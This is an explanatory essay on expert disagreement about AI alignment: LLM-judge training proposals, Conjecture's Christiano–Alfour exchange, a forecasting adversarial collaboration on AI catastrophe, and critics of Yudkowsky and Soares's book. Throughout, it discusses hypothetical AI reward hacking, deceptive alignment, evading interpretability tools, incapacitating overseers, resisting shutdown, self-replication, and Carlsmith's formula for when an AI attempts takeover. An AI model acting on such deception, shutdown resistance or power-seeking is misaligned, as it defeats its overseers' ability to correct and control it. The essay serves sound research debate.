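Bensinger asked what new problem people could solve by asking an AI what is good, since they could already ask a person. Another reply made the same point about phoning a random stranger. The best answer in the thread was that an AI, unlike a person, can quickly give a huge number of judgements with all the relevant details in front of it. Developers could use those judgements to train another AI on far more cases than people could mark by hand.

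Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, turned this into a concrete plan. Developers would use a language model to judge whether each outcome is good and reward a second AI for outcomes judged good, assuming they had some way to make the second AI adopt the intended goal. Barnett said this was basically his proposal and gave it more than a 50 percent chance of working to his satisfaction. He added that people would have to supervise work they could not judge unaided, avoid catastrophic bugs and stop the AIs' values from drifting over time.

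Kokotajlo then asked which goal the second AI was supposed to adopt. The goal could be outcomes that the judge approves of, outcomes that the judge would approve of if nobody had tampered with it, or outcomes that are actually good for people. Suppose the AI finds a harmful text that happens to get a very high score from the judge. An AI with either of the first two goals would have a reason to produce that text. Kokotajlo thought that giving an AI the right goal, and making sure it keeps that goal in unfamiliar situations, was basically the whole alignment problem. If so, the plan assumes that most of the problem has already been solved.

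Soares objected that the hard part is finding a goal that stays good when a very powerful AI pursues it as far as it can. A model can know that someone should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre without helping to solve this problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher explaining MIRI's view as he understood it, said that people's answers to moral questions differ from their values, so an AI that worked hard enough to get approving answers would find outcomes that sound good but are disastrous. He thought the danger would begin before superintelligence, because AIs slightly better than humans would help build their successors, and a small error could grow with each generation.

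A better understanding of human values may not make an AI more likely to adopt them, either. One commenter pointed out that as an AI learns more about the world, every goal, including the bad ones, becomes easier to describe in terms of what it already knows. Suppose that training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that the AI ends up with it. At first, human values take 1,000 bits to describe and some bad goal takes 980. After the AI has learned more, they take 50 and 30. The bad goal's description is still 20 bits shorter, so the AI is still 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to end up with it. These numbers are invented, and real training may not work like this. Barnett's plan could also help by ruling out goals that lead to visibly bad behaviour, though not the goals of an AI that behaves well only during training.

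Yudkowsky accepted that language models were a small reason for optimism, because people might find a way to make an AI do its important thinking in readable sentences. He thought the rise of deep learning was a much larger reason for pessimism, because it produces AIs that are hard to understand. He also wanted a powerful AI to have goals such as changing the world as little as possible, which he did not expect it to learn from human writing because people do not have such goals. A commenter replied that people do write about these ideas, and that developers could use a model's knowledge of them to state a goal, at least roughly.

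How good the judge has to be depends on what the AI could do. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that no human could imagine, and that human concepts may fit them badly. Ordinary people's judgements, or a model's imitation of them, would then be a poor guide even if the AI wanted to follow them. Carlsmith sets a lower standard in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He thinks an AI's motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a dangerous option. Recognising such options is much easier for a judge than ranking every possible future. Carlsmith concedes that this does not deal with an AI that finds a harmful plan its rules happen to allow, or with one that only pretends to be aligned.

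## Arranged discussions: Conjecture's exchanges and the forecasting experiment of 2023

Barnett and MIRI's leaders argued about several questions at once and spent much of their time correcting each other's misreadings. Two organisations have tried to do better by arranging discussions in which participants look for their cruxes from the start.

At the end of 2022, a company called Conjecture invited alignment researchers to written discussions of about two hours, with a moderator where possible. The default topic was "How hard is Alignment?", because Conjecture had found that it disagreed with most people about this. Miotti (2023) explains in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* that the series followed the success of the 2021 MIRI conversations, which included Yudkowsky's with Ngo and Christiano.

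### Christiano and Alfour on the technical problem

On 11 December 2022, Paul Christiano talked to Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture on Slack. Alfour gave three reasons for his pessimism: AI companies are in a race to the bottom, alignment is hard in ways that people handle badly, and the race leaves little time to get better at it.

Alfour's point about the AI race sounds like a claim about institutions, so Christiano asked what Alfour meant by it. It might mean that companies will spend too little on alignment, or that they will keep developing AI despite signs of danger. Alfour was more worried that their spending on alignment would achieve little, because funders can't easily tell good alignment research from bad.

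He thought people are bad at breaking abstract ideas such as "intelligence" and "alignment" into parts they can measure, so researchers get little feedback on their progress. He thought researchers might also fail to predict "phase shifts", in which an AI starts to represent information in a new way. For example, a tool that reads an AI's thoughts from inside its network might stop working if the AI began storing notes on the internet.

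Christiano expected much better feedback. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in ways its developers did not intend, before it became dangerous. He gave better than even odds that they could also study deceptive alignment in the laboratory if it became a problem. A deceptively aligned AI behaves well only so that it can pursue its own goals later. He asked why an AI would start to evade people's tools at about the time it became able to cause a catastrophe. Alfour answered that the evasion might start earlier, but not early enough to leave time for research.

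They then worked through a simple version of Christiano's plan for supervising AI. A planning AI proposes actions, and people use a supervising AI to help them decide how much to reward each one. Alfour imagined a supervisor that could judge plans up to a day ahead. If the planner learned to plan years ahead, it could propose something harmful that the supervisor would miss. Christiano wanted to know what would teach the planner to look that far ahead without also teaching the supervisor, since both would be parts of one network and would learn from the same data. In its summary of the exchange, Conjecture acknowledges that Alfour had been confused about how Christiano's plan worked.

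After Christiano's explanation, Alfour raised a different worry. Even if the planner and supervisor worked well, he expected them to become part of a larger system of models, tools and stored information, which nobody would have aligned. He compared this to how writing, states and markets changed what human societies pursued.

Christiano replied that this only passes the problem on. If people can align the first AI, he said, that AI can work on aligning whatever it builds or joins, and anyone who thinks it would fail has to explain why the second step is so much harder. People who worried before the invention of writing that it would change human values could have left the problem to their descendants, who had a long time to deal with it. He argued that AI will change faster than human culture did, but will also work on the problem faster. Alfour agreed that he had to show why the problem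 would grow faster than AI could solve it, but by then they had only half an hour left.

Both men thought they had found a crux, and Christiano guessed that it explained some, but not all, of their other disagreements. Part of it comes from the word "aligned". A model is aligned₁ if it tries to do what its developers want, and a system is aligned₂ if the models, tools and records in it work together towards what people want. Christiano was mostly talking about aligned₁ models, and he agreed that human feedback and interpretability would do little about the risk Alfour had in mind. So Christiano could say that alignment will probably succeed, and Alfour that it will probably fail, without contradicting each other. They would still disagree about whether aligned₁ models could keep the larger system aligned₂.

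### What they disputed about institutions

Christiano guessed that companies would put 5 to 50 percent of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour guessed 1 to 5 percent. Christiano suspected that Alfour would look at the same spending and say "that's not real alignment", and Alfour agreed.

Suppose a company spends 20 percent of its budget on work that Christiano would count, and Alfour thinks only a tenth of that work is relevant. Alfour would say 2 percent, and both men's forecasts would be correct. They would then have to discuss whether the other 18 percent does any good, which is again a technical question.

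Christiano expected companies to hold back for three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and for one to two years in a typical case where things were going badly. Alfour agreed, and credited much of this expected delay to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which were both worried about the risk and ahead of their competitors.

Christiano and Alfour disagreed about what evidence would make companies slow down. Christiano imagined an experiment in which an AI behaves well while an overseer can correct it, then incapacitates the overseer as soon as it can, without any failed attempts first. He thought the leading companies would take this seriously if tests also showed that a real AI might succeed in a coup. Alfour expected people to dismiss any laboratory result, and he expected a real AI to wait until it was likely to win. Running the experiment and watching how companies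 react could provide some evidence about this disagreement, which does not depend on the meaning of "alignment" or "hard". Christiano also had doubts. He feared that such a demonstration might cause only a short delay, or that deceptive AIs would show no warning signs in the laboratory.

People from DeepMind and OpenAI also took part in the series, but in its retrospective Conjecture announced only two transcripts for publication, Christiano's and one with John Wentworth. OpenAI strongly recommended that its employee not publish, and the discussion with someone from DeepMind was still awaiting approval. Many other people wanted to take part but said their employers would not let them share their views publicly, even though Conjecture let participants edit or veto the transcript. Conjecture then paused the series. Because many people at AI companies cannot explain in public what they mean,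 it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement with pessimists is verbal.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute took a more quantitative approach in 2022, when it ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Participants discussed threats to humanity for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent.

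Some readers suspected that the two sides had not really engaged with each other, so the institute ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the specialists among the concerned participants.

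For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

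| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI just after GPT-4 came out. So the discussions caused little of even the small change shown in the table.

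Scholars who work with their opponents report changing their minds more often than the forecasters did. In the survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said they or their adversary had updated their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. But those scholars could run new studies together, while the forecasters mostly relied on arguments.

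The experiment compared sceptics, who thought a catastrophe this century very unlikely, with a concerned group of moderates and perhaps some pessimists. Christiano, a moderate who put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent that April, would have fitted comfortably into the concerned group. Yudkowsky's near-certainty would have been far above anyone's forecast. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about why pessimists and moderates disagree.

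Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups understood each other, because each could list the other's main arguments. That seems mostly right, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics left out an argument when they summarised the concerned group's case. It was the first on that group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

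### How to measure a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these questions and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink when they learn the answer. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes between very small probabilities, and expressed the result as a share of the original disagreement.

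The best question was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. A sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael gave these chances of catastrophe:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
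| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15 percent chance that METR would find the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5 percent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22 percent. The average gap after the answer is then

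0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

which is one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35 percent of the disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 points.

The gap shrinks only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely METR is to find these abilities. Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction, so Yael's average forecast is still 22.9 percent when calculated with her own 31.5 percent. Using the combined figure of 22 percent lowers her average because it makes the alarming result less likely than she thinks. If the two had agreed on how likely that result was, the expected gap in percentage points could not have shrunk.

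An ideal double crux would resolve far more of a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both think catastrophe is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent likely if it doesn't. But Alice thinks there is a 1 percent chance of such growth, while Bob thinks there is a 44 percent chance. Learning whether the growth happened would remove over 99 percent of their disagreement about catastrophe.

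### What the candidate cruxes explained

No real question came close to this. The table gives each group's median forecast for some of the events, and the share of the disagreement that knowing the answer would remove for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. A negative number means the pair should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement removed |
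|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| A robot can assemble a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| The computing power needed for top results in a major AI field falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
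| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | −2.0% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | −5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

These percentages can't be added, because nobody forecast what would follow if several of the events happened together. They also vary a lot between pairs of participants. Learning the answer to the METR question would remove 23 percent of the disagreement between two participants called Flint and Riley, but it would make some other pairs disagree more.

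Even answering the METR question would not bring the groups' forecasts together at a midpoint. If METR found the abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1 percent, but sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if METR does not find them.

A person's current estimate limits how much they can expect any question to change it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of learning something that raises it above 1 percent, since 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less to begin with. This supports the critics of double crux who think most contested beliefs rest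 on many partial reasons.

The two alignment questions bear most directly on how hard alignment is. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the median concerned forecast from 25 percent to 2 percent. If three of the five named researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda) halved their estimates, it would fall to 6 percent. The median sceptic's forecast would stay at 0.1 percent in either case. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views would matter only if the reasons for it were convincing.

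This is partly because the sceptics had little room to move down. But it also suggests they had other reasons for expecting humanity to survive this century, even if nobody solves alignment. They thought that killing everyone is difficult, that an AI might have no reason to try, and that AI would take longer to become dangerous. A sceptic and a concerned participant could therefore agree about how hard alignment is but disagree widely about the risk.

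Participants disagreed about whether some events would be good or bad news. Ten of the 22 thought that economic growth of more than 15 percent in a year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Such growth could mean that AI had become extremely powerful, or that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it.

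### A century or a millennium

One participant suggested a survey about longer periods and a wider range of outcomes. Besides extinction, it covered AI causing the human population to fall by half, or average well-being to drop below 4 out of 10. The two groups' forecasts became much more alike:

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points | about 170 |
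| Any of the wider outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 points | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result, noting that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. But the survey both widened the range of outcomes and lengthened the period. The wider range accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, while the difference in percentage points shrinks only with the longer period. The sceptics' 30 percent is also not a forecast of extinction.

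The groups expected these outcomes at very different times. The concerned group thought any bad outcome would almost certainly come before 2100. The sceptics put 12 percent on the following century and 20 percent on the remaining eight centuries or so. Both groups gave roughly a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

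If one person says that AI "probably won't" cause a disaster and another says it "might well", they may be thinking of different centuries, in which case their dispute is verbal. The forecasters' dispute was substantive, because the main question specified both the date and the outcome. Whether AI will become dangerous in decades or in centuries is also a substantive question.

The word "high" concealed some of the disagreement. Several sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that a 1 percent risk is a high risk. Another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25 percent chance. A concerned participant could agree with both statements and still give a forecast 200 times higher.

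### Ambiguous questions

The crux questions were worded less precisely than the main question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post was confused by how the institute had defined several events, and thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others listed with it. Among the participants, one said that a forecast about AIs developing dangerous subgoals depended so much on who was judging that it was "essentially meaningless", and a sceptic pointed out that an AI might only barely meet the criteria of the METR question.

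Such ambiguity can make people seem to disagree about the evidence when they are imagining different events. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. A concerned participant may picture an AI holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture something that meets the definition only on a technicality. The two might respond the same way to either event if they saw it happen.

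The word "if" is ambiguous as well. Suppose participants are asked how likely a catastrophe is if the United States passes strict AI laws. The laws might make AI safer, but passing them might also be a sign that AI had become alarming. Someone who considers only the first possibility will lower their forecast, while someone who considers both may raise it. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered both.

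The forecasts also changed when people thought for longer. One question was about two separate events in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant estimated that, if these events happened, the chance of a later existential catastrophe would be 37 percent. When the organisers asked again and allowed about an hour, the median was 17 percent, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. The shares in the table of cruxes are therefore rough, and Rosenberg and colleagues say that many of the questions are not reliably better than others.

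### Why the arguments moved so few people

Better wording might have uncovered stronger cruxes, but Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups reasoned differently. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. As an invented example, if four things must all go wrong and each has a 30 percent chance, the risk is 0.3⁴, or about 1 percent. If four things must all go right and each has an 80 percent chance, the risk is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. Reasonable-looking estimates can therefore lead to very different answers depending on which outcome someone treats as the default.

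Rosenberg and colleagues describe the concerned group as more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's announcement replied that this may not be a general habit, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is too weak.

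That second reply depends on how well superforecasters' track records carry over to questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups predicted too late a date for an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, with experts expecting it in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035.

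## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its sympathetic critics

Many reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, fear an AI catastrophe themselves but said they disagreed with the book. They did not all dispute the same claim, whereas the forecasters of 2023 argued about one question with a fixed date and a defined outcome.

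### The claim and its conditions

The book's text adds conditions that the title leaves out. In the central sentence, Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the sentence in *Book Review* (2025), would add "probably".

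This sentence leaves open whether and when anyone will build a superintelligence. Raemon's defense of the book, *The title is reasonable* (2025), treats the call for a worldwide halt as a second thesis. Someone could accept the central sentence but oppose a halt because they trust a careful company to stop in time. People who reject the sentence might still want a halt if even a 10 percent chance of ruin seems too high to them.

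*So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains how much certainty the book's title is meant to convey. It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a doctor might just possibly save them. But it also calls extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

Readers understand "superintelligence" in different ways. Raemon takes "it" in the title to mean an AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity. Others mean an AI much smarter than the best human experts. A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials) doubted that every AI of the second kind could take over the world, because tasks such as biological engineering may depend on data that reasoning cannot replace. If the commenter is right, the book's claim could still be true of the first kind, but the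 book would need a further argument that developers will build one.

A critic who expects an AI to keep a few humans alive rejects the title's claim that everyone dies, but may still agree that the future would be terrible. Raemon thinks that if someone builds it, there is about a 60 percent chance that everyone literally dies and an 80 percent chance of a catastrophe from which people can't recover.

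### An objection that looks like a denial

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends the book to lay readers in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) but says he is not persuaded of its thesis. He is nonetheless "quite sympathetic" to something like the book's central sentence, and objects that the authors keep switching between that sentence and the title.

The authors need another premise to get from the sentence to the title. One candidate is that the world will hardly have changed by the time someone builds a superintelligence. Shlegeris used to think this was their argument, and made it himself about five years earlier, but he now thinks they take no position on it. The other candidate is that the world may change a great deal, with powerful AIs around for years and researchers far more experienced, but that none of this will affect the outcome. Shlegeris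 thinks the authors believe this second premise, but he rejects it and thinks the book says almost nothing to support it.

Let M mean that methods and understanding are still close to today's when someone builds a superintelligence. Once someone builds one,

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | M) × P(M) + P(catastrophe | not M) × P(not M).

The central sentence only gives a value for P(catastrophe | M). In this invented example, two people agree about that value and about how likely M is:

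| | Chance of M | Catastrophe if M | Catastrophe if not M | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Critic | 20% | 95% | 20% | 35% |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the critic disagree substantively about the chance of catastrophe, by 60 percentage points. But someone who compared the critic's 35 percent with the book's title would wrongly conclude that the critic rejected the book's central sentence.

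Shlegeris's complaint about switching seems fair, because other descriptions of the book also omit its conditions. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, asked GPT-5 Pro to summarise the book. Its summary described building a superhuman AI as predictably fatal, without mentioning current techniques. The host of a 2026 interview with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, introduced the book as a warning that the path we are on will almost certainly end our species.

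Long-time readers may also be hearing an older argument in the book. One of them complains in *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* that Yudkowsky and Soares used to assume a fairly sudden takeoff and still sound as if they do, even though they now try to argue from a broader picture.

### How different is different enough?

A commenter on Raemon's essay accused it of defending the book with a motte and bailey, which means retreating to a modest claim under criticism and returning to a bold one afterwards. The modest claim is that everyone would die if developers built a superintelligence by scaling up today's methods without understanding them better. The bold claim is that everyone will die on the present course unless there is a miracle or a very long pause.

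The commenter expected developers to hand AI research over to AIs trained with roughly today's methods, and thought the authors meant to cover this case. But would people still have "anything remotely like the present understanding" after a million AIs, each somewhat smarter than a human, had each worked on alignment for 100 years?

The claim's meaning depends on what "techniques" covers. Techniques₁ are today's training methods and knowledge. Techniques₂ also include whatever AIs trained this way go on to invent. Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim about techniques₁, but neither he nor the commenter accepts it about techniques₂.

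Raemon thinks "anything remotely like" sets a high bar, so several more years of ordinary progress in interpretability would not be enough to escape the condition. But Raemon also says that if people survive because they learned useful things, their understanding was no longer close to today's. This makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone who survived by knowing enough would fall outside it. To avoid this, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have to specify in advance how much new knowledge would count. Raemon agreed that people could reasonably disagree about where to draw the line, and decided to add this to the essay.

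The same commenter also roughly estimated the risk for a company that spends 5 percent of its resources on safety and tries to build an AI it can trust with all its safety work. The company would fail about 70 percent of the time if it divided those resources as companies probably would, and about 25 percent of the time if it divided them ideally. If it succeeded, its AIs would have about an 80 percent chance of keeping their successors safe. The total risk would then be 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 76 percent in the first case and 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 40 percent in the second. The commenter called the model crude and later decided that one of the estimates behind the 70 percent was too pessimistic, but didn't give a new total. Someone far less confident of disaster than the authors can still think that the odds are bad and that they depend heavily on how well companies behave.

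Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded to such hopes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He expects people and AIs below superhuman level to make "basically" no progress on alignment during a race. He argues that an AI too weak to notice that its own preferences conflict with ours is probably too weak to do the alignment work. He compares a gradual takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers for a coup, and tests from before that day may be weak evidence of what he will do after it.

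Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 about the same question, whether lessons from weaker AIs carry over to stronger ones. Bensinger's answer would support the premise that Shlegeris thinks is missing from the book, but it depends on a judgement about future research that Shlegeris does not share.

### MacAskill and the call for a halt

In a short review on the social network X, MacAskill objected that the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AIs to help align the next. He also thought that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic. He quoted the book's call to make it illegal, everywhere on Earth, for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing. He said this was extremely unlikely to happen, and that a badly designed ban could do harm by letting lagging companies catch up.

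Bensinger read MacAskill as more or less calling on governments to let the race continue, and as opposing monitoring of the computing power used for AI. MacAskill answered that he held neither view. He admitted that he had worded his sentence about regulation poorly, and said that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable.

Part of the misunderstanding came from MacAskill's description of the risk of an AI takeover as "enormously important". Bensinger later told Shlegeris that he had thought this might be a polite way to describe a risk of one in 10,000, whereas Shlegeris guessed that MacAskill meant about 5 percent. MacAskill himself gave a range of 1 to 10 percent in a podcast. Shlegeris added that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "plan Y guarantees that this will be fine", even when Y isn't a plan.

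The authors' supporters had similar complaints. Oliver Habryka guessed that MacAskill was objecting to crude measures such as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs. Bensinger replied that the authors suggest eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 as a possible threshold for international monitoring, not as a limit on ownership.

Once these misreadings are corrected, MacAskill and Bensinger still disagree about strategy. MacAskill thinks a reasonable estimate of takeover risk could be from 1 to 40 percent, and wants to try many measures that each help a little. He fears that people who hear that only a decades-long ban can save them will give up. He once tried to persuade somebody who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. Bensinger replies that anyone who saw a one in ten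 chance of a plane crashing would stop their family from boarding, and that MacAskill should warn about AI more loudly.

MacAskill also questioned Bensinger's statement that present alignment work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, asking how anyone could be so confident that all of it will be insufficient, even with help from AIs and extra time. Another commenter asked how anyone could be confident that it will be enough. Each question is a good reply to a different conclusion. To argue for a halt, one only has to show that developers have not made a strong case for safety, but the claim that everyone will die requires showing that nearly every hope will fail. Shlegeris largely accepts the case for a halt, since he wants developers to keep the probability of extinction below an extremely low limit and says they are not on track to do so.

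### Does imperfect alignment have to be fatal?

Some critics reject the book's central claim. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the authors defend a probability of death above 98 percent. He considers that unreasonable for something so complex and poorly understood, but he would defend a figure above 20 percent, which he thinks is enough to support many of the book's practical conclusions. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* goes further, arguing that today's ordinary training could plausibly produce AIs that keep following instructions even when they are free to do anything.

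Carlsmith makes the most detailed objection of this kind in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. A superintelligence with such drives would find new ways to satisfy them, few of which would allow people to flourish. In chapter 5 they write that among an AI's many preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI could always use a little more matter and energy.

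Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange. But wanting more resources is not enough to make an AI seize power, he says, because other motives may outweigh it. He considers four things:

- **Ambition (A)** is how much the AI wants the power it would gain.
- **Failure aversion (F)** is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.
- **Inhibition (I)** is how much it objects to the methods it would have to use.
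- **Satisfaction (S)** is how happy it is with the best option that does not involve going rogue.

If p is its chance of success, a rough way to combine them is that the AI tries to take over when

p × A > (1 − p) × F + I + S.

Suppose A is 100, F is 60, I is 20 and S is 10. If p is 0.5, the left side is 50 and the right side is 60, so the AI behaves. If p rises to 0.99, the left side is 99 and the right side is about 31, so the AI tries to take over. The formula and numbers are only an illustration, but they show what each side of the debate has to establish. An open-ended preference makes A greater than zero, but that is not enough to cause a takeover attempt if the attempt is risky or the AI strongly objects to it. Once success is almost certain, failure aversion (F) hardly matters, so inhibition (I) and satisfaction (S) have to be strong enough to hold the AI back.

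Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI would give up almost nothing by taking over. This may be true of a vastly superior AI, but it is less plausible for the intermediate AIs that he hopes will help with alignment. His objection is therefore strongest for AIs that many people would not call superintelligent, though Raemon's definition of superintelligence includes any AI that could defeat humanity.

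Carlsmith also uses Yudkowsky's distinction between a sovereign AI, whose values are so good that people could safely let it run the universe without ever correcting it, and a corrigible AI, which has imperfect values but still accepts correction and does not take over. He agrees that current methods can't produce a safe sovereign, but he thinks developers should aim for corrigible AIs, which can tolerate more error. He compares an AI that refuses to go rogue to a program that recognises cats, which makes strange mistakes on specially altered pictures but is still reliable on most ordinary ones. Similarly, an AI might have a concept slightly different from our "honesty", which he calls "schmonesty", and still refuse to lie whenever it matters.

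Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the general objection in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of their online supplement. They agree that alignment doesn't have to be perfect and that skilled designers could in principle leave some room for error. But they say that an AI that is nice 95 percent of the time today won't necessarily produce even a partly good outcome.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* uses hypothetical outcomes, which it doesn't offer as predictions, to show that an AI would have to care about people in just the right way. An AI with nearly all human values but no preference for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever. One that cared a little about people getting what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or keep people living by the values of the 2020s forever. It might also count nematodes as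 people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals.

This is a good answer to someone who expects a ruling AI with roughly human values to treat people well, but it doesn't fully answer Carlsmith. "Imperfectly aligned" can mean that an AI controls the future with slightly wrong values (imperfect₁), or that it sometimes behaves oddly but never takes control (imperfect₂). Carlsmith grants that an imperfect₁ AI would be disastrous if it pursued its long-term values hard enough, but he hopes for AI that is imperfect₂.

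The authors do address imperfect₂, more briefly. They say that getting an AI to accept correction matters much more than listing the right values for it. But accepting correction would require "a certain sort of injury to its steering abilities", which they expect to become harder to maintain as the AI grows more capable. They also describe MIRI workshops where mathematicians worked on the problem and nobody had a really good idea. Carlsmith thinks that research of this kind has focused too much on agents that maximise one fixed goal over time. He would rather treat accepting correction as a rule about actions, much as an honest person refuses to tell a lie now even to prevent five lies later.

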